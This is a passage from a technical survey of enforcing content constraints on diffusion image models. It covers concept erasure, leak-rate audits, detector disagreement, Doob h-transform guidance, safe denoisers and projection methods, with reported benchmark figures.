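Concept erasure targets one kind of content, such as nudity, an artist's style or a type of object. *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that fine-tune the network, methods that calculate new weights directly, and methods that intervene during sampling without changing the weights.

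ESD, a widely used fine-tuning method, trains the network to give a new noise estimate for the forbidden prompt:

ε̂(no prompt) − w × [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

This is the classifier-free guidance formula with a minus sign, so the prompt pushes the picture away from the concept. UCE needs no training and calculates new weights for the layers through which the prompt influences the picture. RECE repeats this kind of edit, each time searching for an input that still brings the concept back. Safe Latent Diffusion changes no weights and steers the sampler away from unsafe content.

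Some erasure methods come with proofs, but these hold only under demanding conditions. EraseFlow trains a model to treat a forbidden prompt, such as "nudity", like a safe one, such as "fully-dressed person". Kusumba and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches exactly zero, both prompts lead to the same distribution of pictures. Even then, the forbidden prompt would produce violations as often as the safe prompt does, and the proof doesn't cover other prompts that ask for nudity. In tests on unsafe content, EraseFlow failed about 1% of the time when combined with other defences, compared with 16% for the best previous result.

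In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) aim to make pictures statistically independent of whether the prompt contains the concept. They call the erasure provable but acknowledge that training rarely achieves exact independence. They bound the remaining dependence by log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible classifier guessing from a picture whether the prompt contained the concept. Successful erasure brings e close to 0.5, where the bound goes to infinity and so provides no useful guarantee.

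*M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested models from which researchers had erased one of ten objects. With ordinary text prompts, the object appeared in an average of 96.1% of pictures before erasure. It still appeared in an average of 26.5% after ESD, 18.5% after UCE and 15.0% after a third method, Receler. Depending on the method, cars reappeared in 44% to 59% of pictures, but birds in only 3% to 10%.

Stronger erasure can also damage the model. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures for 67.6% of unsafe and adversarial prompts. The erasure method AdvUnlearn reduced this rate to 0.4%, but it also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, from 26.5 to 23.9. Another method, DES, reduced the rate to 1.0% with a CLIP score of 25.5.

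One test without the erased concept is weak evidence that a model can no longer generate it, because the concept can return with different initial noise. The training method in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* therefore focuses on the regions of noise where the concept still appears instead of sampling all noise evenly.

### Counting leaks in 1,500 pictures

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most careful counts for erased models. Zhu calls the violation rate for an erased concept its leak rate. Zhu generated 1,500 pictures from each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using DDIM without step noise and rotating through four prompts that explicitly asked for nudity. NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts, labelled the pictures. Zhu repeated the test with 931 less explicit prompts from the sexual category of I2P, a standard benchmark.

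| Model | Leak rate, explicit prompts | 95% interval | Leak rate, I2P prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.2% | 86.5–89.8% | 19.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 85.5% | 83.7–87.3% | 14.1% |
| UCE | 16.4% | 14.6–18.4% | 9.9% |
| ESD | 9.8% | 8.3–11.4% | 1.9% |
| RECE | 1.4% | 0.9–2.1% | 1.4% |

The intervals are exact, so they don't rely on a bell-curve approximation. Each contains the true rate with at least 95% probability, but it accounts only for chance variation, not for the effects of using other prompts or samplers, or for errors by NudeNet.

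Violation rates depended heavily on the prompts. The unedited model's rate was more than four times as high on explicit prompts as on I2P, which accounts for most of the sixfold increase for Safe Latent Diffusion. Zhu stresses that sixfold increase and interprets it as a sign that the defence works only for the kind of prompt it was designed for. Comparing each method with the unedited model is more informative. Safe Latent Diffusion prevented 28% of the violations on I2P and only 3% on the explicit prompts. Zhu describes the edited models as stable across the two sets, which fits RECE but not ESD, whose rate rose fivefold.

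The results for objects varied even more. After UCE, churches still appeared in 85.9% of the images generated from prompts for a church, compared with 7.0% after RECE. The model produced no golf balls in 1,500 attempts after RECE, though by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. An erasure method's leak rate therefore depends on the concept, so developers can't assume that a rate measured for one concept will hold for another.

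### The least-action barrier

Counting requires many pictures and gives little information about leaks too rare to appear in them. Zhu proposes a second measure, the least-action barrier, which is the minimum effort needed to steer the erased model into producing the forbidden concept. With the model's weights frozen, a program adds a push uₜ at each denoising step and adjusts the pushes until two detectors, one based on CLIP and the other on the image model DINOv2, both recognise the concept. The effort is half the sum of the squared pushes, multiplied by the step length.

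In theory, the minimum average amount of steering needed to guarantee that the finished picture shows the concept is −log P(E), where E is the event that it does and P(E) is the probability of E without steering. If we keep only the unsteered runs that end in E, each becomes 1/P(E) times as likely as before, so the KL divergence between the selected runs and all unsteered runs is log(1/P(E)) = −log P(E). For a sampler that adds noise at each step, the average amount of steering is the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered runs. Among the ways to make E certain, this divergence is smallest when the steered runs have exactly the same distribution as the selected runs, which gives −log P(E).

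On this scale, a leak rate of 16.4% corresponds to a barrier of 1.8, and a rate of 1.4% to a barrier of 4.3. Zhu estimated the barrier for nudity at 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. The RECE estimate, if taken literally, would mean that the model leaks less than once in 10⁹⁷ pictures, but NudeNet flagged 21 in 1,500.

The estimates are too high because the program doesn't find the least steering needed to reach the concept. It searches for one fixed series of pushes from each starting point, while the ideal method would adjust the pushes during each run. The search can also stop at a local optimum. When Zhu ran it two and a half times as long, several barriers fell by 40% to 50%, and restarting it changed the results by 8 to 38 units. A low barrier therefore proves that the concept can be reached with little steering, but a high one may only mean that the search missed a way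 to do so.

Zhu therefore bases every claim on the ranking of models, which stayed the same with longer searches. Across 18 combinations of concept and method, those with higher barriers tended to leak less, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). In all 18 comparisons between two methods that had erased the same concept, the one with the higher barrier leaked less. Zhu used different detectors to count the leaks and to compute the barrier.

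This record is less impressive than it looks because eleven of the 18 comparisons involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which has a near-zero barrier and a very high leak rate. Only seven compared two edited models. A much simpler measure, the distance between the edited weights and the originals, ranked 18 of 19 pairs correctly, though an auditor can measure the barrier without the original weights. The test also doesn't match the theory, because the barrier's link to −log P(E) assumes noise at each step and the sampler that produced the counted pictures adds none.

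The barrier gives some information about when a concept is settled during a run. Nearly all of the steering effort fell in the early, noisy steps, which fits the evidence that a picture's main content settles early. For a model with parachutes erased by UCE, the pushes from the first half of the run alone brought the parachute back every time, while those from the second half did so in only a third of runs.

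Steering could also help measure very rare leaks. A program can steer sampling so that the rare event happens often, then weight each run to correct for how much the steering favoured it. In a two-dimensional test problem, Zhu used this method to estimate a probability of about 3 in a billion for an event that never occurred in 200,000 ordinary samples. Zhu has not yet shown that it works for images.

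### A repair that left no detected leaks

Zhu also used the failures found by the audit to repair five models, each with a different concept erased by UCE or RECE. The repair collects pictures in which the erased concept returned, converts them into the kind of numerical input that a prompt would produce, and applies another UCE-style edit to remove those inputs. Zhu tested each repaired model on 1,500 pictures generated from new seeds.

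The UCE model's nudity leak rate fell from 16.2% to 0 in 1,500 pictures, and the exact interval puts the true rate below 0.25%. The zero depends on the detector, since a second one flagged about two of the same pictures (0.13%). The final test used new seeds but not new kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show how the repaired model would respond to other requests.

Part of the improvement did not require the audit. When Zhu removed ten random directions instead, the leak rate fell to 1.4%. The UCE edit had left the concept largely intact, and almost any further edit seems to have disrupted it. The audit made more difference for a RECE model with churches erased, where removing random directions increased the leak rate from 7.1% to 8.8%, while the targeted repair reduced it to 2.1%.

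Repairing the church model also considerably changed its pictures for unrelated prompts. Zhu measured an FID of 89 between pictures from before and after the repair. A gentler repair had a leak rate of 2.3% and an FID of 61. A harsher one reduced leaks to 1 in 1,500, but its FID was 288 and its pictures matched their prompts noticeably less well. For a concept that is hard to remove, eliminating the last few percent of leaks can therefore reduce quality more than a developer is willing to accept.

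### How far detectors disagree

All these rates depend on automatic detectors, whose results differ widely. Zhu ran a second detector, which classifies the whole picture instead of looking for body parts, on the same 1,500 pictures per model. It flagged 44.3% of the unedited model's pictures, compared with NudeNet's 88.2%, and 3.5% of ESD's, compared with 9.8%. For UCE, it flagged more than NudeNet did, 20.2% compared with 16.4%. A third detector, based on CLIP, flagged between 29% and 99% of pictures from models for which NudeNet flagged 0.8% to 18%.

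The detectors also disagreed about individual pictures. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was no higher than 0.21. But on the explicit prompts, all the detectors ranked the erasure methods in the same order. The evidence that RECE leaks less than UCE is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular leak rate.

Detector errors matter most when the true violation rate is low. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, it will flag about 15 in 1,500 from a model that never violates the constraint. NudeNet flagged 21 of RECE's pictures. Zhu calculates that with plausible error rates, the true figure for RECE would be between 0% and 0.45%, so the published interval of 0.9% to 2.1% describes how often pictures are flagged, not necessarily how often they contain nudity. For UCE, the same correction gives 12.3% to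 17.3%, so the concept undoubtedly survives.

Broader categories of harm show the same pattern. In *No Safe Dose*, the filtered model's violation rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% across the four classifiers, though all four rated it safer than the original model. Of these classifiers, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of the training pictures, while LlamaGuard flagged 12.8%. A developer filtering with LlamaGuard instead of LlavaGuard would have had to discard about ten times as many pictures to claim a collection with 0% unsafe content.

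The guarantee in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) accounts for classifier errors, which Zhu's intervals leave out. Its upper bound on the failure probability adds together the measured failure rates, the estimated errors of the classifiers and a margin for sampling error. In the paper's example, 99% confidence requires about 138,000 samples for some of the estimates. The resulting bound for violent pictures from SDXL-Turbo was 73.7%, which is loose, but no eraser had been applied to the model. Measuring the classifiers' errors still depends on somebody knowing the right labels.

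### Old models and new ones

Zhu chose Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, because all the erasure methods in the comparison have public weights for it. A smaller model derived from it showed the same pattern, but newer generators have different architectures and often use flow matching. The barrier would need a new definition for these generators because their samplers add no noise at each step for the pushes to act on, and the leak rates may also differ.

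Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts on 17 models with downloadable weights, released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures was higher for newer models, rising by about 6 percentage points per year. More capable models follow unsafe prompts more faithfully and draw the results more realistically, so the share can rise even if developers are no less careful. Some developers also try to prevent only illegal content, which is a narrower target than the nine categories in the test.

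## Steering the sampler toward permitted outputs

A developer can also leave the network unchanged and correct each output during sampling, so the constraint can differ between users. Most methods for doing this are forms of guidance, which adds a correction to the denoising steps. For any constraint with an exact test, probability theory defines a correction that would remove every violation, but practical methods only approximate it.

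### The exact correction

Let C be the permitted set, and define

H(x, t) = P(the final sample lies in C | the run is at x at time t)

This is the chance that a run will comply if the sampler carries on as usual, with fresh step noise. By Bayes' rule, the runs that end in C have density pₜ(x) H(x, t) / P(C) at time t. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes the constant P(C) and leaves

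s_C(x, t) = s(x, t) + ∇ log H(x, t)

A sampler that follows s_C instead of the ordinary score s produces exactly the model's distribution restricted to C, with the permitted outputs in their original proportions. This method is called Doob's h-transform, where h is the usual symbol for the function called H here. It also works without step noise, and *h-Flow* (2026) gives the formula for the probability-flow equation.

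In the example with clusters around −3 and +3, suppose only the left cluster is permitted. When the landscape splits, at t ≈ 1.14, a run at +1 has an 11% chance of ending on the left. The ordinary score there is −0.28, and the correction adds −1.85, a strong push to the left. A run at −1 already has an 89% chance of ending on the left, so the correction adds only −0.23.

Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) prove in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* that the corrected process ends in C with probability one, even though it adds fresh noise throughout. As the run nears its end, H falls towards zero outside C, so ∇ log H grows without limit and the push can overcome the noise. The proof also requires initial noise that favours starting points with a high H. When the initial noise carries almost no information about the outcome, H is nearly the same at every starting point, so ordinary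 noise is a good substitute.

### Why the exact correction is out of reach

H is hard to compute because it averages over every way the run could still end. *ENCORE* (2026) calls exact guidance intractable for this reason, and the survey *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025) identifies this average as the main computational bottleneck.

Estimating H by simulation is too slow. Finishing 100 copies of the run at each of 1,000 steps, with about 500 steps left on average, would take 50 million network evaluations per picture. That still wouldn't give the gradient, which shows the direction in which to steer the sample. And if only one completion in 10,000 complied, nearly every batch of 100 would contain none, giving an estimate of zero.

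In *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove that no fast method for sampling outputs that meet a given constraint works in every case. Their proof assumes, as modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which a computer can evaluate quickly but can't invert in any reasonable time. Suppose that every data example consists of a random string u followed by f(u), where f is a one-way function. Generating examples is easy, because a program can pick u and compute f(u). But to generate an example with a prescribed second half, a sampler would have to find a matching u, which means inverting f.

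This simple version leaves open whether a network could learn the score of such data. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(u) as a small shift of a fine grid of values. Heavy noise blurs the grid until the second half looks like ordinary Gaussian numbers, while under light noise a network can still recover the bits. A network of moderate size can therefore approximate the score well at every noise level. Ordinary sampling is provably fast, but sampling under the condition is hard.

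If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, conditioning on m measured values can take time exponential in m. Rejection sampling also takes time exponential in m, so under this assumption no general method can be much faster than rejection sampling.

The theorem describes the worst case, in which the permitted outputs are extremely rare. If a tenth of a model's outputs comply, rejection sampling is practical no matter how complicated the data is. The difficulty in the worst case comes from a limit on computation, not from chance or imperfect learning, since the score is accurate and the condition has a precise mathematical form.

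Later papers examine where that limit lies. According to *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026), the problem is intractable without further assumptions even when the preference is a quadratic function of the output. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (2026) points to positive results that rely on special structure or a weaker standard of accuracy. *ReGuidance* (2025) notes that existing methods work remarkably well on photographs of faces, which are highly redundant, but that it is easy to construct natural goals on which they fail. Success on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another.

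### Testing the denoised estimate

The usual substitute for H is to apply the test to the denoised estimate, which the network provides at every step. Tweedie's formula computes it from the score:

x̂₀ = [xₜ + (1 − ᾱₜ) s(xₜ, t)] / √ᾱₜ

Let L(x) measure how badly x violates the constraint, with L(x) = 0 for permitted outputs. The guided step is then

xₜ₋₁ = (ordinary step from xₜ) − w ∇L(x̂₀)

where the gradient is taken with respect to xₜ and w sets the strength of the push. This needs no additional training, but L must be differentiable, and the program has to trace the gradient back through the network.

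The shortcut tests the average of the possible outcomes, whereas H is the share of outcomes that pass the test. Gupta and colleagues call the resulting error the Jensen gap, and it can be as large as possible. Suppose that only values between −1 and +1 are permitted in the two-cluster example. For a run halfway between the clusters, the denoised estimate is 0, which passes, but almost every actual outcome is near −3 or +3 and violates the constraint.

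Such false passes are common early in a run. At t = 3, the denoised estimate passes in about 97% of unguided runs. At the split it still passes in about 17%, although only about 3 final outputs in 100,000 comply. Guidance on the estimate would push the runs that fail the check towards the centre, where the model has almost no data. With a weak push they end in one of the clusters anyway, and with a strong one they may end at values that comply but hardly ever occur in the data.

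The opposite error occurs if the constraint permits only values below −2 or above +2. Nearly every outcome then complies, but the estimate of 0 does not, so guidance alters runs that needed no correction. The score is exact in both cases, so better training wouldn't help.

### What the network predicts

Real networks add errors of their own to the estimate, and these depend on what the network learned to predict. DDPM predicts the noise and flow matching the velocity, while some recent models predict the clean picture directly. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, compare the three. Suppose that a state z consists of a share a of the clean picture and a share 1 − a of noise. The estimates are then

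- from the noise: x̂₀ = [z − (1 − a) ε̂] / a
- from the velocity v, the clean picture minus the noise: x̂₀ = z + (1 − a) v̂
- from the clean picture: x̂₀ is the network's output

Computing the denoised estimate from predicted noise multiplies any error in the prediction by (1 − a)/a, where a is the picture's share of the state. When the state is 1% picture, this factor is 99, compared with 0.99 for predicted velocity and 1 for a predicted clean picture. Noise prediction is therefore least reliable in the early steps, when the composition forms. A perfect network would give the same denoised estimate with all three targets, so these errors come from imperfect learning.

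Lee and Lee tested this on data that lie along two crossing lines in 512-dimensional space. They trained three networks that differed only in their target and applied the same strong guidance to each. With the clean-data target, 93.3% of the samples stayed close to the lines, compared with 21.5% for velocity and 0.5% for noise.

They then guided large image models towards particular bird species and judged the results with a separate classifier. When both models reached an accuracy of about 26.6%, the one that predicts clean images had an FID of 32.9 against real pictures of the species, compared with 38.1 for the one that predicts noise. Under stronger guidance, the noise-predicting model's accuracy rose to 29.6%, but many of its birds had the same pose and dark background. The models also differ in architecture and size, so the experiment with crossing lines is better evidence for the cause.

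### Classifiers for noisy states

Classifier guidance avoids the denoised estimate. A developer trains a classifier on noisy examples to predict whether the clean version satisfies the constraint, which is an estimate of H itself. In Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, a program labels each clean example 1 if it passes the test and 0 if it fails, adds noise, and trains a small network Ĥ to predict the label from the noisy version. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is exactly H. The test can be any program, because nobody has to differentiate it. During sampling, the noise estimate becomes

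ε̂(xₜ, t) − γ √(1 − ᾱₜ) ∇ log Ĥ(xₜ, t)

Guidance is the h-transform when γ = 1 and Ĥ is perfect, but practical systems use larger values of γ. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe guidance as a controlled departure from the h-transform and say that identifying the distribution it actually samples from is an open problem.

Jaiswal and Farooque tested four simple rules about pixels, such as a minimum share of red pixels, on a model for 32-pixel images. Without guidance, the model satisfied each rule between 16.5% and 31.3% of the time. With guidance at γ = 5, it satisfied each at least 95.9% of the time. Guidance was much less effective at making Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce greyscale pictures. Even though a short program can check that rule, compliance rose from 7.2% to only 60.0% at the strongest setting.

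Some of the remaining error arises because Ĥ is fitted to noised training examples, which reflect how often real pictures comply, while the exact correction needs the rate for the model's own runs. When Jaiswal and Farooque cut the sampler from 1,000 steps to 100, the share of unguided pictures that satisfied the red-pixel rule rose from 31.5% to 46.0%. The average gap between predicted and actual compliance on the model's runs grew from 0.051 to 0.155, although strong guidance still achieved 99.5% compliance.

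The size of the push also matters. Since ∇ log H equals ∇H / H, runs with poor prospects tend to get a larger push. Under heavy noise, when all runs have similar prospects, the push is small. Some methods discard these differences by rescaling every push to a fixed length. When Jaiswal and Farooque made the push the same size for all runs at a given step, without changing its average size, compliance fell by 17.0 to 18.5 percentage points on two of the rules.

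Guo and colleagues bound the error of a sampler that uses a learned Ĥ. The bound multiplies the base model's error by 3/(2ρ), where ρ is the share of the data in C. If 1% of the data comply, the factor is 150. The bound also assumes that the learned push is within a fixed distance of the exact one everywhere. This is a demanding assumption for a hard constraint, because the exact push can grow without limit near the end of a run and a network's output normally can't.

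### Steering away from unsafe content

Safe Latent Diffusion uses the image model's own response to text instead of a classifier. Write D for the denoised estimate with no prompt, D(user) for the estimate given the user's prompt, and D(unsafe) for the estimate given a fixed list of unsafe terms. The sampler uses

D + λ [D(user) − D] − μ [D(unsafe) − D]

The λ term is classifier-free guidance. The μ term pushes the picture away from whatever the model associates with the unsafe terms, and the sampler adjusts μ during the run. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) object in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* that μ grows with the distance between D(user) and D(unsafe), although a small distance is what indicates danger. The method also depends on the model linking the unsafe terms to the unsafe content, which may explain why it prevented so few violations in Zhu's leak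 counts.

Kim and colleagues use unsafe pictures instead of words. Their theorem follows from the fact that the denoised estimate is an average over safe and unsafe outcomes. If C is the set of safe pictures and D_safe and D_unsafe are the averages over each kind of outcome, then

D = H D_safe + (1 − H) D_unsafe

Solving for D_safe gives

D_safe = D + [(1 − H)/H] (D − D_unsafe)

The weight (1 − H)/H is the odds that the run will end in an unsafe picture. The weight is 0.25 when the chance of an unsafe picture is 20%, and 9 when that chance is 90%. A sampler that used D_safe exactly would be another form of the h-transform and would produce only safe pictures. In a two-dimensional test, Kim and colleagues found that halving the correct weight let some samples into the unsafe region, while doubling it also kept samples out of nearby safe areas.

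The practical version departs from the theorem. It estimates D_unsafe as a weighted average of a few hundred unsafe pictures, 515 in the tests on nudity. It replaces the odds of a violation with a measure of how close the current state is to noised versions of those pictures, multiplied by a constant that the developer tunes. It applies the correction only early in the run, and only when this measure exceeds a threshold. Errors in D_unsafe matter most when a violation is likely, because the exact weight is then large and would multiply those errors by 99 at a 99% chance of a violation.

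Kim and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three sets of prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. They combined it with Safe Latent Diffusion and with SAFREE, which removes unsafe meanings from the numerical form of the prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged, and the FID on ordinary prompts.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
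|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% | 36.59 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE + safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% | 22.55 |

The safe denoiser helped in every comparison and added only about 0.02 seconds per picture. It made the largest difference on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, which avoid explicit words and so give text-based defences little to detect. Even so, the best combination failed on nearly half of those prompts.

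Broad categories are also harder to avoid than narrow ones. When Kim and colleagues used the method to stop an image model from producing Chihuahuas, the share of images that a classifier recognised as Chihuahuas fell from 68% to 0%. When they used it to keep women out of generated portraits, the share of women fell only from 64.0% to 55.6%. A small set of examples can represent a dog breed much better than women in general.

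### Optimising the prompt and the noise

Peng, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization*, treat the random draws as something to choose. Their program first generates a complete picture and has a classifier called Q16 rate how inappropriate it is. If the rating is too high, the program traces it back through the whole run and adjusts both the numerical form of the prompt, c, and all the noise, τ:

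(c, τ) ← (c, τ) − α ∇ [L(x₀) + λ R(τ)]

L is the rating of the finished picture x₀, α is the step size, and R penalises noise that no longer resembles Gaussian noise. The program then generates the picture again, repeating the process until L falls below a threshold or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Because the program rates the finished picture, it avoids the Jensen gap.

Peng and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 331 I2P prompts that were especially likely to give inappropriate pictures. For the unprotected model, they generated ten pictures per prompt and kept the safest, but Q16 still classified 43% of those kept as inappropriate. Optimisation reduced this to 1% but lowered the CLIP score, which measures agreement with the prompt, from 27.26 to 23.89. With a smaller step size, the score was 25.82, but 12% of the pictures were inappropriate. More than 60% of the prompts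 needed at most three rounds, which took under 20 seconds.

Changing the noise alone left 20% of outputs inappropriate. Peng and colleagues explain that the prompt mainly determines what an image shows, while the noise mainly affects how it looks. For the hardest prompts, even a favorable noise sample is therefore often not enough to produce a permitted image.

Peng and colleagues write that the method offers "a guaranteed level of safety", but it can enforce only a rating from Q16. In a separate test, a picture counted as inappropriate if at least two of four independent vision-language models flagged it. By that test, 31% of the unprotected model's pictures and 5% of the optimised ones were inappropriate. This is about a sixfold reduction, compared with 43-fold when Q16 rated the pictures. They interpret the independent result as ruling out overfitting to Q16. It does show that most of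 the improvement is real, but the gap between the two reductions suggests that some of the optimised pictures exploit Q16's mistakes. On 50 adversarial prompts about violence, Q16 flagged none of the pictures and the other models flagged 8%.

### Running many samples in parallel

Particle methods correct a poor estimate of H by comparing many runs, called particles. A program starts K runs and periodically does the following:

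1. It advances every run with the sampler.
2. It multiplies each run's weight by Ĥ(new state) / Ĥ(old state), so that runs whose prospects have improved count for more.
3. It draws K runs from the current ones in proportion to their weights. Promising runs are copied, unpromising ones tend to disappear, and the weights are reset.

At the end, the exact test replaces Ĥ, and any run that ends outside C gets zero weight. If the program also weights the starting points by Ĥ, the intermediate guesses cancel when all the factors are multiplied, leaving only the final test. As K grows, the surviving samples therefore approach the exact restricted distribution even if Ĥ is inaccurate.

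Twisted samplers also push each run along ∇ log Ĥ and adjust the weights to compensate. Feynman–Kac steering allows many choices of intermediate score and needs no gradients, so it also works with tests that can't be differentiated.

With a finite number of runs, every sample that passes an exact final test still satisfies the constraint, as in rejection sampling. But there may be no such samples, or they may be nearly identical. If one output in 1,000 complies and the intermediate scores carry no information, 16 runs have a 1.6% chance of producing a permitted sample. Misleading scores can lower that chance further. In the two-cluster example with only the middle permitted, scores based on the denoised estimate would favour runs near zero, almost all of which later end in a cluster and fail the final test. Gupta and colleagues' theorem also applies here, so in the worst case the number of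 particles must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem.

Better intermediate scores take more computation. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes a choice between shortcuts that introduce bias and simulated completions that vary a lot and require heavy computation.

Jaiswal and Farooque compared their guidance with SVDD, which draws several candidates for each next step and selects among them by how well each is expected to turn out. They tested both on small molecules, using a filter for properties relevant to drugs that 54.3% of unguided molecules passed. With five candidates per step, SVDD raised the pass rate to 96.0%, and 97.8% of its molecules were distinct. Guidance reached 96.8%, with 83.2% distinct. SVDD therefore preserved more variety, but it took 7.4 times as long as the model's standard sampler. SVDD can also choose only among the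 candidates the sampler produces. For greyscale pictures from Stable Diffusion, its success rate was only 9.0%, with 16 times as much computation as guidance.

### Why more guidance doesn't become a guarantee

Many guidance methods aim for a softer target than the restricted distribution. They try to multiply the probability of each output by e^(λr), where r is a reward, as *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes. Suppose that r is 1 for permitted outputs and 0 for the rest. A violation rate of v then becomes

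v / [v + (1 − v) e^λ]

If v is 10%, this gives a violation rate of about 0.07% at λ = 5 and 0.0005% at λ = 10. The rate never reaches zero for any finite λ. These figures also assume that the sampler draws exactly from its target distribution. A real sampler only approximates the push and takes steps of finite size, so its violation rate can be higher.

Stronger guidance also reduces sample quality. In *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026) explain that when guidance is applied to the denoised estimate, weak guidance leaves violations, while strong guidance moves sampling off its normal path and produces unrealistic samples. The table shows both effects for Jaiswal and Farooque's red-pixel rule. FID here compares the generated pictures with real ones that satisfy the rule.

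| Method | Pictures satisfying the rule | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 100% | 48.4 |
| Guidance, γ = 2 | 97.2% | 48.8 |
| Guidance, γ = 5 | 100.0% | 58.2 |
| Guidance, γ = 15 | 100.0% | 93.1 |
| Fixed-length push, γ = 5 | 100.0% | 187.0 |

The row for rejection sampling shows that pictures can satisfy this rule without getting worse. The loss in quality comes from pushing too hard. With γ above 1, the push favours states in proportion to H^γ instead of H. A state with a 90% chance of complying should get twice the weight of one with a 45% chance, but at γ = 15 it gets about 33,000 times the weight. The sampler therefore produces mostly the kinds of picture most likely to comply and few of the other permitted ones. The fixed-length push, which is also too strong in the noisiest steps, mostly produced red fields with a small object in them.

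Strong guidance can also exploit errors in the compliance measure. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) lists this problem, known as reward hacking, and loss of variety as the risks of pushing hard towards a high reward.

Varying the guidance strength between steps can ease the trade-off. Barthakur and colleagues learn a separate strength for each step by minimising the average violation over a small set of examples. This also doesn't guarantee that an individual output will meet the constraint. In a test that used 50 network evaluations to fill a square hole in noisy photographs, the learned strengths lowered FID to 33.11, from 59.06 with constant guidance.

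The 100.0% figures in the table come from 3,000 pictures per setting, which is too few to rule out a violation rate of 0.1%. For a hard constraint, the developer still has to test each finished sample and discard the failures. Guidance reduces the computation this takes. With the greyscale rule, rejection sampling alone would need about 14 draws for each accepted picture, while the guided sampler would need 1.7, each taking about 27% longer. If the final test is a fallible classifier, it should not be the one that steered the run, because the steering may have pushed samples toward pictures that this classifier wrongly accepts.

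## Forcing every sample into the permitted set

Testing samples and discarding the failures works only if some samples pass. When the constraint is an equation, practically none do, so the program has to move each sample into the permitted set C instead of waiting for one to land there. The basic operation is again projection:

Π(x) = the point y in C that makes ‖y − x‖² smallest

A program could project only the finished sample. If it computes Π exactly, the output lies in C for every possible draw of the noise, even if the network is badly trained. But the output may still be useless. In the example with clusters around −3 and +3, suppose only numbers up to 0 are permitted. Half of the runs end near +3, and projection moves all of them to exactly 0, a value the data almost never take. Rejection sampling would have returned numbers near −3.

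### Projection after every denoising step

Projected diffusion, a method from 2024, spreads the correction over the whole run:

xₜ₋₁ = Π(ordinary step from xₜ)

Later denoising steps can adjust the rest of the sample to fit each correction. Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* that the theoretical guarantees for this method cover convex sets. Every point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point inside it, and a program can find that point by moving steadily closer. If C has holes or separate pieces, the program may stop at a point that is nearest only within its neighbourhood, or fail to find a permitted point at all.

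In the two-cluster example, the result also depends on the step noise. With a deterministic sampler and an exact score, projection moves every run that starts above 0 to 0 at the first step. The score at 0 is zero by symmetry, so these runs stay there, and half of the outputs are again exactly 0. Step noise keeps moving such a run off 0. Projection undoes the moves to the right, but the moves to the left let the run drift towards −3. When the steps are very small, the outputs have exactly the distribution of the permitted data. This exact match depends on the symmetry of the example, but it shows that step noise can help a sampler satisfy a constraint well.

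A more general difficulty is that constraints describe clean data, while the intermediate states are noisy. Suppose that every permitted picture has an average pixel value of 0.5. At step 500 of a DDPM run on 32-pixel pictures, the clean picture has a weight of about 0.28, so the average pixel value should be about 0.14, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Projection raises the average to 0.5, roughly 20 standard deviations from the averages the network was trained on at that step. A developer could rescale the target at each step for this constraint, but there is no obvious way to rescale a rule such as "no two atoms may overlap".

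### A protein in a box

Christopher, Seamann and colleagues tested projected diffusion on protein design. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and RFDiffusion, a widely used diffusion model, generates the positions of the atoms in the chain's backbone. In one task, all atoms had to lie inside a rectangular box but outside a cone-shaped region within it, which was left empty for another molecule. This permitted region is not convex. The backbone also had to keep realistic bond lengths and angles between neighbouring atoms. A design counted as usable if it met the constraints and had a realistic structure.

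| Method | Constraints satisfied | Realistic | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFDiffusion alone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guidance with 200 particles, started near the box's centre | 27.4% | 93.8% | 24.2% |
| Projection after every step, box and cone only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection after every step, all constraints | Never converged | – | 0% |
| Projection of the predicted clean protein | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |

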